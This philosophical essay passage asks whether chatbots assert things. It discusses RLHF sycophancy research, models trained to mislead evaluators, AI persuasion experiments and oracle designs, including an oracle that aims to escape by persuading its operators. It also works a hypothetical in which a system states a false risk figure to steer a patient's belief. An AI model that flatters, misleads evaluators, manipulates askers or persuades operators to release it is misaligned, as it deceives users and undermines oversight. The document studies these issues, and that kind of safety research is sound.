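Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, likewise thinks that speakers don't need Grice's intentions to take part in conversation. A passer-by who finds a note reading "It's raining" can reasonably treat it as information about the weather, even if somebody scribbled it absent-mindedly without meaning to communicate anything. Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. Chatbots respond to norms, for instance by changing their answers when users correct them, but they don't own them, because they don't treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable.

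### A test using Moore's paradox

Moore's sentence from section 4, "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining", can be used to test how well models understand assertion, because it is absurd only when asserted. If a pupil reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it, she makes sense.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested eleven freely downloadable language models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They followed each of 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", with "but that's okay" (an ordinary sentence), "but I don't believe that" (Moore's kind) or "but it isn't" (a contradiction), and asked the models whether a speaker called Robin made sense. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often. People rank them in the same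 order. Rewording Moore's sentences made little difference.

The researchers then changed the story so that Robin was reading from a worksheet in class and adding a comment of her own. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the proportion of "yes" answers when the models reasoned before answering and when they didn't. In the last row, Robin says, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that," and none of this is on her worksheet.

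| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's kind of sentence, with the first half on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moore's kind of sentence, not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

Most of the models were sensitive to whether Robin was asserting something or reading it aloud. The researchers next tested whether the models took Robin's state of mind into account. They described twelve situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and what she was doing. In some prompts, they gave a model a situation and asked how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. In others, they gave it a sentence and asked how likely each situation was.

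A model that reasons about Robin should give consistent answers. If it predicts that she would never say Moore's sentence in a certain situation, it should rule out that situation when she does say it. But when the models reasoned before answering, they accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted between 2 and 34 per cent.

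The researchers also examined 1,741 *reasoning traces*, the text a model produces before its answer. When the models had no information about Robin's situation, 70 per cent of the traces rejected the sentence by citing a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief. No trace worked from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned that certain sentences are odd, but not what assertion requires of a speaker.

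The mismatch may be less serious than it looks, because if you hear Robin say something you were sure she would never say, you still have to explain it. Most of the models also predicted that Robin would say what she believed even when her evidence was against it, and the researchers take this to mean that the models follow a belief norm. But the models were asked what Robin was *likely* to say, and people usually say what they believe. The researchers acknowledge that larger models might behave differently and that traces may not show how a model reached its answer. In any case, the models were judging Robin's remarks, and someone can judge assertions correctly without making any.

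### What each account would require

Marsili argues in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* that machine outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. This would explain why people feel both that chatbots assert things and that they don't. The table applies the idea to the accounts in sections 2 to 6.

| What assertion involves | What a machine would need | Do present chatbots have it? |
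|---|---|---|
| Intending the hearer to believe *p* | An intention about the asker's belief, meant to work through the asker's recognising it | Doubtful |
| Intending the hearer to think that the speaker believes *p* | An intention about what the asker thinks the machine believes | Doubtful |
| Intending to be understood | An intention that the asker recognise which claim it is making | Doubtful, though it needn't care about being believed |
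| Adding to the common ground | The ability to keep track of what both parties accept, and to propose additions | Partly, judging by their behaviour |
| Representing oneself as believing or knowing | The ability to present itself as a believer or knower | Their wording often does this, but it's unclear whether that is enough |
| Being informative | Outputs that it produces partly because they are true | Partly, if developers have trained them for correctness |
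| Taking on a commitment | The ability to defend and withdraw claims, and liability to blame | They can defend and withdraw claims, but probably aren't liable to blame |
| Being subject to a norm | Whatever makes the norm apply to it | Perhaps, if some grasp of the norm is enough, but not if it must have something to lose |
| Inviting trust | The ability to give the asker its word | Doubtful, if nobody can hold it to its word |

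The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides accounts of assertion into those about the speaker's relation to the content and those about the speaker's relation to the hearer. Machines generally seem to qualify as asserters more easily on accounts of the first kind, because it's easier to train a system to output truths than to give it intentions about its users or make it answerable to them.

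### Learning from an answer that nobody asserts

If the chatbot that output "23.40" has no communicative intention, the first two steps of the argument can't both be true of it. If telling requires such an intention, as step 2 claims, then the chatbot hasn't told the woman when her train leaves. But its answer was useful to her, so step 1 is false. If we instead use "tell" loosely enough that any useful answer counts as telling, step 1 is true, but step 2 is false of the chatbot. Either way, we can't conclude from the usefulness of its answers that it aims to make her believe them.

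The woman can still find out when her train leaves. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who regard the chatbot's outputs as meaningless, think people can get true beliefs, and sometimes knowledge, from them. But if the chatbot can't give her its word, she needs some other reason to rely on it, such as its record on train times. She is then more like the detective in section 1 who checked a suspect's story against phone records than like someone who takes a guard's word.

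Someone may rely on a chatbot's answer much as she would rely on a thermometer, but a thermometer's reading doesn't depend on what people like to read. According to Stone and Stojnić, chatbot training selects outputs that score well on a model of what human raters prefer, and flattery seems to be a natural side effect. When Guinzburg sent ChatGPT a link to one of her essays, it called the essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI wanted her to believe this, and perhaps ChatGPT had no intentions at all, but its training may still have favoured those words because of how people react to them.

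## How a belief aim can arise without an intention

A drug company asks a copywriter for twenty versions of a warning that some tablets cause drowsiness. He doesn't care whether anybody believes them. The company shows each version to a few hundred people and prints only the one that most readers believe.

The copywriter does not intend the warning to be believed, but its aim at belief could come from the practice of printing warnings or from the test that the company used to choose the wording. The practice survives largely because people learn true things from warnings, and this warning has the wording it does because people believed it when it was tested.

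Section 7 gave reasons to doubt that present chatbots have intentions about what their users believe. If they don't, step 3 of the argument can't rest on the nature of telling. But a chatbot could still get something like a belief aim from the human practice it takes part in, or from the test developers use to choose between possible versions of it.

### What signals are for

In *Convention* (1969), the American philosopher David Lewis explained how signals can get their meanings from the way people coordinate. In one of his examples, the sexton of a Boston church hangs up lanterns to tell Paul Revere whether the British are coming by land or by sea. The sexton needs a plan for which signal to show, and Revere needs a plan for which warning to give when he sees it. If the signal is either one lantern or two, each man has four possible plans, including two that ignore what he sees. That makes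 sixteen pairs of plans. In two of them Revere always gives the right warning, because both men take one lantern to mean land and two to mean sea, or both take them the other way round. In two others he always gives the wrong warning, and in the remaining twelve he gives the right warning for only one of the two routes.

Either of the good pairs would do. Once the men have settled on one, neither has any reason to change his plan as long as the other keeps to his. This is roughly what Lewis means by a convention.

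In a later paper, "Languages and Language", Lewis applied the idea to whole languages. On his view, a population speaks a language if it has a convention of *truthfulness and trust* in that language. Speakers try to say only what is true in it, and hearers tend to believe them. A speaker can do her part without caring whether anyone believes her, since believing is the hearer's part. Lewis didn't think most speakers were so indifferent. He thought that an interest in communicating keeps the convention going, and he argued that people who signal by convention generally also satisfy Grice's conditions.

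Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, relies less on what speakers want. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she explains what sentences are for much as biologists explain what organs are for. Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and their doing so helps explain why animals still have hearts. Something can have a function that it rarely performs. Sperm are for fertilising eggs, for example, though hardly any do so.

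Millikan applies this to indicative sentences, the kind people use to make statements. Speakers keep using them only if hearers' responses are useful to speakers often enough, and hearers keep responding only if doing so is useful to hearers. False beliefs are seldom much use to the people who hold them. So Millikan argues that indicative sentences persist because they produce true beliefs, and that producing true beliefs is their function. She often compares language to honeybee dances, which persist because they send other bees to nectar, though bees presumably have no intentions about each other's beliefs.

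This leaves open why speakers don't ruin the practice by lying whenever it suits them. Mitchell Green had compared the norms of assertion to what biologists call *handicaps*, such as a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Peter Graham replied in "Assertions, Handicaps, and Social Norms" (2020) that the norms are deterrents instead. The tail burdens even a healthy peacock, whereas honest speakers lose nothing when others punish liars. Graham thinks such social norms help keep assertions reliable enough for people to go on listening to them.

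As with the speed limits in section 6, someone can take part in a practice without sharing its purpose. A parish may pay a man to ring the church bell at noon because people set their watches by it, while he does it for the exercise. The purpose limits when he can ring, since the parish would sack him if he kept ringing at half past eleven. But he would ring in the same way even if the whole town distrusted the bell and ignored it.

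### Grice's conjecture about institutions

Grice doubted that such practices could be explained without speaker meaning. In his 1969 paper, he conjectured that any institution whose function is to supply artificial substitutes for natural signs must have something like speaker meaning as its central concept.

An example from his later paper "Meaning Revisited" illustrates the idea. A creature that groans involuntarily gives an onlooker evidence that it is in pain. If the creature groans on purpose, and the onlooker notices, the groan is no longer evidence in the same way. The groan can still inform him if he sees that the creature wants him to think it is in pain and he trusts the creature. The creature's intention then replaces the natural connection between pain and groaning as his reason for believing that it is in pain.

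This seems plausible for institutions that people set up for themselves. But even if the conjecture is true, it requires only that speaker meaning be part of the institution, not that every signal come from a speaker. Chatbots may be like the traffic lights in section 7. A chatbot's words could depend on what generations of English speakers have meant, without the chatbot meaning anything when it outputs "23.40".

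### A speaker who is rewarded for true beliefs

In the *rational speech act* model, a speaker chooses words for their effect on a hearer's beliefs. The cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman developed this mathematical model to explain how people understand more than the literal meaning of words. In the simplest version, described in *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework*, a listener reasons about a cooperative speaker who is trying to inform a naive listener. Goodman and Frank's review, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, extends the model to puzzles such as irony and hyperbole by letting the listener reason about the speaker's goals.

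A handout from Stanford CS224U, a university course, gives the speaker's formula. In slightly different symbols, when the true state of the world is *w*, the speaker chooses an utterance *u* with a probability proportional to

exp(α(log L(*w* | *u*) − cost(*u*)))

L(*w* | *u*) is how likely the listener thinks *w* is after hearing *u*, from 0 to 1. The cost is the effort of saying *u*. The number α measures how consistently the speaker picks the better utterance. If α is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very high, she nearly always chooses the best one.

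Suppose there is a blue square, a blue circle and a green square on a table. The speaker wants the listener to know that she is thinking of the blue circle, but she can say only one word. A naive listener divides his credence equally between the shapes that fit the word. If no word costs anything, the model gives these results:

| Word | Listener's credence in the blue circle | Chance of saying it, α = 1 | Chance of saying it, α = 4 |
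|---|---|---|---|
| "Circle" | 1 | 67% | 94% |
| "Blue" | 1/2 | 33% | 6% |
| "Square" or "green" | 0 | 0% | 0% |

When α is 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so the words have weights of 1 and 1/2, and "circle" gets two thirds of the total. When α is 4, the weights are 1 and 1/16. If "circle" were harder to say and had a cost of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the speaker would be equally likely to say either word.

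A cleverer listener can use these numbers to infer which shape the speaker means. With α at 1, a speaker thinking of the blue square would say "blue" half the time, and one thinking of the blue circle would say it a third of the time. So if all three shapes were equally likely at first and he hears "blue", he should be 60 per cent confident that she means the square.

The formula contains no rule against saying false things. It rewards the speaker only for the listener's credence in the truth. She still never says "green" when she is thinking of the blue circle, because the naive listener takes every word to be literally true.

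Now suppose the hearer is the countersuggestible man from section 3. The shop is open, and the speaker wants him to know it. If she says "It's open", he ends up 30 per cent confident that it's open, but if she says "It's shut", he ends up 90 per cent confident that it's open. With α at 1 and no costs, under the formula, she now says "It's shut" 75 per cent of the time. With α at 4, the figure is about 99 per cent. Her goal is still for him to believe the truth, which most people would approve of.

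### When a false figure leaves the asker better informed

The same thing can happen with an answering system. A man asks one how likely it is that an operation on his knee will leave him worse off. The best available estimate is 10 per cent. He is frightened of surgery, so he will believe the risk is 30 per cent if the system outputs "10%", and 10 per cent if it outputs "5%".

Designers could score these answers by how far either the stated figure or the man's final credence is from the best estimate. A common method is to square the difference. The third answer in the table gives the true figure and explains what it means, and we can suppose that this leaves the man with a credence of 12 per cent.

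| Answer | His final credence | Squared error of his credence | Squared error of the stated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10%" | 30% | 0.04 | 0 |
| "5%" | 10% | 0 | 0.0025 |
| "10%", with an explanation | 12% | 0.0004 | 0 |

If the designers score only his credence, the false answer scores best, even ahead of the careful explanation that nearly everyone would prefer. If they score only the stated figure, the explanation scores the same as a bare "10%", although the explanation leaves him much better informed. If they add the two errors together, the explanation scores best. But if the system can't find an explanation that works, the false "5%" still scores better than the bare "10%", by 0.0025 to 0.04.

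Suppose the system is sophisticated enough to have intentions, and outputs "5%" in order to leave him believing that the risk is 10 per cent. On Grice's 1957 analysis, it means neither that the risk is 5 per cent nor that it is 10 per cent. For 5 per cent, condition (1) fails because the system doesn't intend him to believe that figure, and conditions (2) and (3) fail with it. For 10 per cent, condition (1) holds, but condition (2) fails because the plan depends on his not recognising the intention. Condition (3) then fails too, since an intention he hasn't recognised can't be his reason for believing it. The answer resembles the handkerchief that section 2's schemer left near the scene of a murder, except that it leads the man to a true conclusion.

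Grice's 1969 version gives a less clear result, which depends on why the man thinks the figure is too low. If he thinks that the system sincerely estimates the risk at 5 per cent but is too optimistic, the answer can meet the revised conditions, just as the remark to the countersuggestible man did. The answer can't meet them if he thinks that the system is understating the risk to spare his feelings.

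The false figure of 5% works only if the man doesn't know why the system chose it. If the system added that it had halved its estimate because he tends to exaggerate risks, he would know that the real estimate was 10%, and would presumably go back to thinking that the risk was 30%. This makes it hard to defend "5%" as a translation of the estimate into his own odd way of using numbers, since translators can explain what they are doing without spoiling the translation.

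### Armstrong's dilemma

Choosing between these two scores raises the dilemma from Stuart Armstrong's post *Oracle AI*, described in section 1. Scoring answers by strict accuracy can produce useless ones, such as a list of atomic positions, while scoring them by people's reactions can reward manipulation.

Armstrong suggests that designers might avoid this by giving an AI the goal of making people's beliefs more accurate while leaving their values almost unchanged, if they could program it to distinguish the two. An answer about the positions of atoms would then score badly because nobody would learn anything from it, and so would an answer that changed what people cared about. He says this would settle what counts as an accurate answer and remove that part of the risk, though some other parts would remain.

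The goal is much better than pleasing the asker, but it doesn't rule out the false "5%". The man's belief about his knee becomes more accurate, and his values stay the same. Armstrong could reply that the man also acquires a false belief about the system's estimate, which should count against the answer. Whether this is enough to rule the answer out depends on how much weight the designers give each belief. Most patients care more about their knees than about a machine's estimate, so weighting beliefs by how much they matter to the asker would favour the false answer.

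It may also be hard to separate beliefs from values. A woman who learns how farmers keep pigs may stop eating bacon. Perhaps she has only applied the values she already had to new facts, or she has come to care about pigs. A system with Armstrong's goal would need to distinguish these cases, because in the second it might have a reason not to tell her the facts.

### Training on approval

Most chatbot developers have relied heavily on whether people like the answers, and have not tried to measure whether users' beliefs become more accurate. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people pick the answer they prefer from each pair they are shown. Developers train a second program, called a *reward model*, to predict these choices, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Bengio and colleagues object that this method rewards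 outputs for their effects on evaluators. Section 9 considers designs that avoid this.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what this does to *sycophancy*, which they define as affirming a user's belief even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

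old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Imagine that a man tells a chatbot that antibiotics cure colds. Before this training, the chatbot corrects him 80 per cent of the time and agrees with him 20 per cent of the time. Raters who see one answer of each kind prefer the agreeing one 73 per cent of the time, which on the standard model of such choices makes its reward one point higher. If β is 1, the chatbot will now agree with him 40 per cent of the time. If β is 2, it will agree 65 per cent of the time, and if β is 3, 83 per cent. Even a slight preference can have a large effect if the training pushes hard enough. If raters preferred the agreeing answer only 55 per cent of the time, a β of 5 would again bring the figure to about 40 per cent.

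This calculation doesn't require the chatbot to represent the man or his beliefs. Training makes some answers more common because of how people reacted to similar ones, as the drug company did with its warnings.

Shapira and colleagues then looked at real reward models. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an objection, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers got a higher average reward. They then had a chatbot produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Where the agreeing answers had earned more reward on average, choosing from more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic. On the other questions, it made a correction more likely. So in this experiment, approval favoured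 the truth more often than not.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, give another reason not to blame everything on raters. They point out that agreeing with people is often right, as when what they say is true. They examined three collections of human preferences. *HH-RLHF* comes from crowdworkers whom Anthropic asked to choose the more helpful answer, *Chatbot Arena* from users voting on a public website, and *Community Alignment* from people in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more, or less, than the answer it beat. The last column gives the differences for claims about moral or personal matters that the researchers' grading program labelled false.

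| Data | Agreed more | Agreed less | Difference | Difference for false moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers most often agreed with the user to the same degree. The preference for agreement is weak overall, and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. But the Chatbot Arena figure for false claims is large, and Shapira's formula shows how training can magnify even a small preference. Much seems to depend on who the raters are and what the developers ask them to judge.

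In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it before the launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

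Sycophancy is mostly about telling people what they already believe. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) comes closer to showing that training can select for being believed. The researchers compared a model trained on an ordinary, imperfect reward with one rewarded only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. The second model became more accurate, but people approved of its answers only slightly more than before, or even less. Its training didn't reward good explanations on factual questions, so evaluators often said they were unsure whether it was right. The first model's answers won much more approval, but evaluators also accepted more wrong answers from it. The researchers conclude that the imperfect reward taught it to persuade people even when it was wrong. The second model's unconvincing answers are a mild case of the other side of Armstrong's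 dilemma, since a correct answer is less useful to someone who can't tell whether to rely on it.

People don't reliably give lower ratings to a system that misleads them, either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers had told the model to argue for or against the theory. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and came away trusting AI more. A developer who used these ratings as a reward would be training the model to mislead. But telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

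### Whether the aim belongs to the system

Section 1 suggested that we can detect a belief aim by asking what a speaker would have done with a different hearer. The leaflet's warning about drowsiness fails this test because its wording stays the same when a reader doubts it, though the company would have printed another version if readers had reacted differently. A chatbot that always gave the same answer to the same question would be like the leaflet, however its developers had selected it. Its training would have aimed at approval or belief, but the chatbot itself needn't aim at anything.

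Real chatbots seem to change their answers to suit the person asking. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before a question, fourteen models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often on average. But a previous conversation with a *different* person also made them more agreeable, so they may have been responding partly to a generally personal setting, without working out what this user wanted to hear.

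Even a chatbot that did work this out would differ from the father in the tent, who varies his methods until his daughter believes one particular thing. A sycophantic chatbot varies the claim instead. It doesn't aim to make anyone believe that antibiotics cure colds, and it might output the opposite to someone who already believed the opposite. Its training has favoured something more like getting people to accept whatever it outputs. Step 4 applies to that aim too, because the aim gives a system reason to choose its words by how the asker will respond.

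A system can therefore acquire the goal of shaping its askers' beliefs, or something close to that goal, if its developers select it based on what askers believe or approve of. This can happen even if the developers never wanted it to persuade anybody.

### Openness and the size of the effect

Section 2 described Grice's speaker as having an open aim that the hearer can refuse. Recent experiments suggest that open attempts at persuasion, not only hidden ones, can be effective and dangerous.

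Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

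This shows that an open attempt at persuasion can have a large effect on people who are free to disagree with it. It doesn't show that openness itself makes persuasion work better. People may have heard far more arguments in the open conversation, because it was entirely about the subject, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up.

Telling people about an attempt to persuade them can still weaken it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The bot moved their attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A label saying it was an AI made no real difference, probably because nearly all of them already knew. When the researchers also showed people the bot's instructions, including one to hide its persuasive goal, the effect fell to 6.3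 points and people argued back more in their own minds.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which concealment made a chatbot less effective at selling. One product in five was sponsored, and the chatbot tried to sell those products. When the researchers told it to hide what it was doing, which limited how hard it could push, 40.7 per cent of shoppers chose a sponsored product. More than half did so when they had been warned that the chatbot would promote certain products.

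These effects may not last. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI changed people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. The immediate effect still matters if someone has to decide soon after getting an answer, as the man with the bad knee might.

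Velez and colleagues think that experiments like these overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. Most people who want help with a spreadsheet won't sit through an argument about economic policy. This protects people less when they have asked about the same subject on which an answer could mislead them. The man with the bad knee has already started the conversation, and he wants the system's answer about his operation.

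## Answering systems with no stake in being believed

The examinee in section 3 gets his marks if his answer, 1815, matches the one on the examiner's list, so he has no reason to try to change her mind about Waterloo. Designers could train an answering system the same way, by comparing its answers with ones they already know. The people who later used it would learn from a system whose score had never depended on what they believed.

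If this works, step 3 of the argument is false, because such a system gives useful answers without aiming to influence what its askers believe. Step 4 then doesn't apply to anything.

### When the examiner is wrong

Suppose the examiner copied her list of dates from a book that puts every battle a year late. A candidate who notices this will get full marks by adding a year to the true date. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider systems that earn the best possible marks in whatever circumstances they meet. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every such system ends up giving the answers the evaluator believes.

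Labelling every training example correctly doesn't solve the problem either. In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer labels pieces of computer code as correct or incorrect, and all her labels are right because the code is simple. A system can match every label by working out whether the code is correct, or by working out whether the engineer would think so. The two approaches give different answers only later, when the code has a bug too subtle for her to spot. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that doesn't favour one equally successful system over another may produce either kind.

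A system can predict the engineer's opinion without trying to change it. If she makes up her mind before she sees its answer, it can earn marks only by matching her opinion. But if she reads its answer and reasons first, it can also earn marks by convincing her. The evaluators in section 8 who accepted more wrong answers from a model trained on an imperfect reward were in this position. So marking a system like an examinee removes the reason to persuade only if nothing it writes can affect what counts as the right answer.

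### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

For questions about the future, the world eventually supplies the right answer. The trouble is that people may have read the forecast by then and acted on it, so the forecast can affect what counts as right. Armstrong and O'Rourke try to prevent this with a *counterfactual oracle*, which works as follows:

1. Someone asks for a figure that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next year.
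2. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, which it does only occasionally.
4. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the operators give the oracle a score of zero and switch it off. Only then do they read the answer.
5. If the device does erase the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true figure and scores the oracle on how close it came.

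The oracle's score is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't, F is the true figure and o is the oracle's answer. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the oracle's expected score is highest when its answer is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities it assigns them. A common example is −(F − o)². If the oracle assigns equal probability to profits of 4 and 8 million, an answer of 6 makes S −4 either way. An answer of 8 makes S either 0 or −16, which averages −8.

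The oracle has to choose its answer before the device acts. It scores zero whenever people read the answer, so only the occasions when nobody reads it affect which answer is best. Its best answer is therefore its estimate of the profit if nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle has the goal of escaping and some answer would persuade its operators to release it. Even then, giving that answer would not raise its score, because the operators read it only after the score is fixed at zero. The same is true of an answer that is merely convincing. The man with the bad knee in section 8 exaggerated every risk he heard, but a counterfactual oracle has no reason to tell him 5 per cent instead of 10, because he never sees the answers that are scored. For the same reason, it has no incentive to add the explanation that would have helped him.

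This looks like a counterexample to step 3. The oracle's answers can be useful, but it would give the same answers to someone certain to disbelieve them.

The design restricts what people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors try the treatment when the device erases the answer. Some patients would have to agree to the treatment without seeing the forecast they had asked for.

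Its answers can also be wrong about the world in which people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors and customers saw a forecast, the company made 70 per cent of what it would have made if nobody had seen it, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The table applies this rule to a company that makes 6 if nobody sees a forecast.

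| Forecast that people see | Profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

Training reduced the network's error on erased forecasts to zero. The network was still wrong on the forecasts people saw, because it kept forecasting 6 for a company that then made 7.8.

People sometimes want a forecast of what would happen if no forecast were given. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about risks, where the best predictions are ones that people can prevent from coming true. If an oracle forecasts that a bridge will collapse, the council can close the bridge. Such a forecast is less useful to an investor who reads "6".

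The design also fails if people get the forecast some other way. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect that operators who lose an answer will ask again, perhaps in different words. They also describe two AI companies, each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. In the table, if one oracle forecasts 6, the other should forecast 7.8, because people will still see the first forecast when the device erases the second. The first oracle should then forecast 8.88, and so on up to 10.5, where neither can score better by changing its forecast. The two oracles thus reach a self-fulfilling forecast, even though each is scored only on answers that nobody reads.

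Rubi and Johannes also doubt that asking about an imaginary world is enough to make a system indifferent to the real one. Someone whose friends ask whether Harry Potter would beat Superman may choose the answer that will impress them. The scoring does not reward a counterfactual oracle for doing this, but training might still produce a system that does it. According to Rubi and Johannes, nobody yet knows how to reliably train an oracle to ignore its own influence.

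### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer before the scoring, but the oracle can choose only from a short list that its designers think safe. In the extreme case, an oracle that can answer only "yes" or "no" would have difficulty persuading anyone to do anything. Each score must also depend on one answer alone. Otherwise, the oracle might have reason to spread a dangerous message over many harmless answers.

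This *low-bandwidth oracle* has fewer ways to influence people but may have as much incentive to. If it has to name the company whose shares will do best next week, and investors buy whatever it names, it may get the best score by naming a company whose shares will rise because investors believe the forecast. Step 4 therefore applies to this oracle, even though it has few words to choose from. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking it only questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it.

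### What people say and what is so

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues hope that the disinterested predictor mentioned in section 1, which they call Scientist AI, will make hiding answers unnecessary. Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build a safer kind of AI. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described Scientist AI as still under construction, and as a future guardrail for other AI systems.

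The central component is the *Predictor*, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its fixed training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad initial assumptions and accounting for everything in a fixed collection of data. The target doesn't depend on what the asker believes or would like to hear.

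Most of the available data is things people have said, and a system that learned to continue such text might also learn to flatter and deceive. So an earlier stage labels every item. Direct measurements, computed results and proven statements go into the data as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a Flat Earth Society web page, which stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The data would record as true that the page stated this, but not the claim itself.

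The Predictor still has to estimate whether the claim is true. The training method makes it treat the truth of *x* as one possible explanation of why somebody said *x*. An accelerating Earth fits badly with the rest of the data, so the claim should get a tiny probability.

The man in section 8 who said that antibiotics cure colds likewise gave the Predictor evidence about his own opinion, but very little about antibiotics. The Predictor can answer yes when asked whether a friendly chatbot would agree with him, and still answer no when asked whether antibiotics cure colds, because these are separate questions.

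The plan depends on the Predictor keeping such questions apart. Friedl and colleagues hold that their results also apply to Scientist AI. A Predictor might learn to treat "*x* is true" as if it meant "a sensible person would say *x*", and nothing in the data might reveal the difference. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training favours the factual reading. A single fact about a drug can explain the reports of hundreds of doctors, patients and laboratory instruments, so a system that has to account for all these reports does better if it represents the fact. This is plausible where people disagree and there are measurements to check them against, but less convincing where nearly everybody shares a mistake that no measurement reveals. Bengio and colleagues present this part of their case as an assumption that needs testing, and say they have only partly solved the problem of getting a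 system to reveal what it knows.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

*Consequence-invariant training* forbids the kind of selection that the drug company in section 8 used to choose its warning. Developers may not reward the Predictor for what its answers lead people to think or do, or keep the version that users liked best. They also may not keep the version whose forecasts were most accurate after release, since people can make a forecast accurate by acting on it. They may record what happened and add it to the data for a later round of training, where it is treated like any other evidence.

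The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, like the hospital clerk in section 1.

Bengio and colleagues also define the idea mathematically. Roughly, a Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when the questions are changed by swapping possible futures that the initial assumptions treat as equally likely.

In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a marker moves one step left or right at a time. If the chance of a step to the right is whatever the Predictor announces, between 25 and 75 per cent, any announcement in this range will be accurate, so rewarding accuracy can't stop the Predictor from steering the marker. It could keep the marker near position 5 by announcing 75 per cent whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 25 per cent whenever it was to the right. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this, because swapping left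 and right has to leave its behaviour unchanged. If it pushes the marker to the right at −3, it has to push it equally hard to the left at 3. It could still steer the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

They don't require every Predictor to pass this test, since an imperfect one will make lopsided mistakes. The training only has to treat a Predictor and its mirror image alike, so that it never favours one for the direction in which it steers.

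### Honesty without a hearer

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend on its initial assumptions, its data and the kind of model it is, and not on any goal about what the answers will cause, so an honest Predictor can be wrong.

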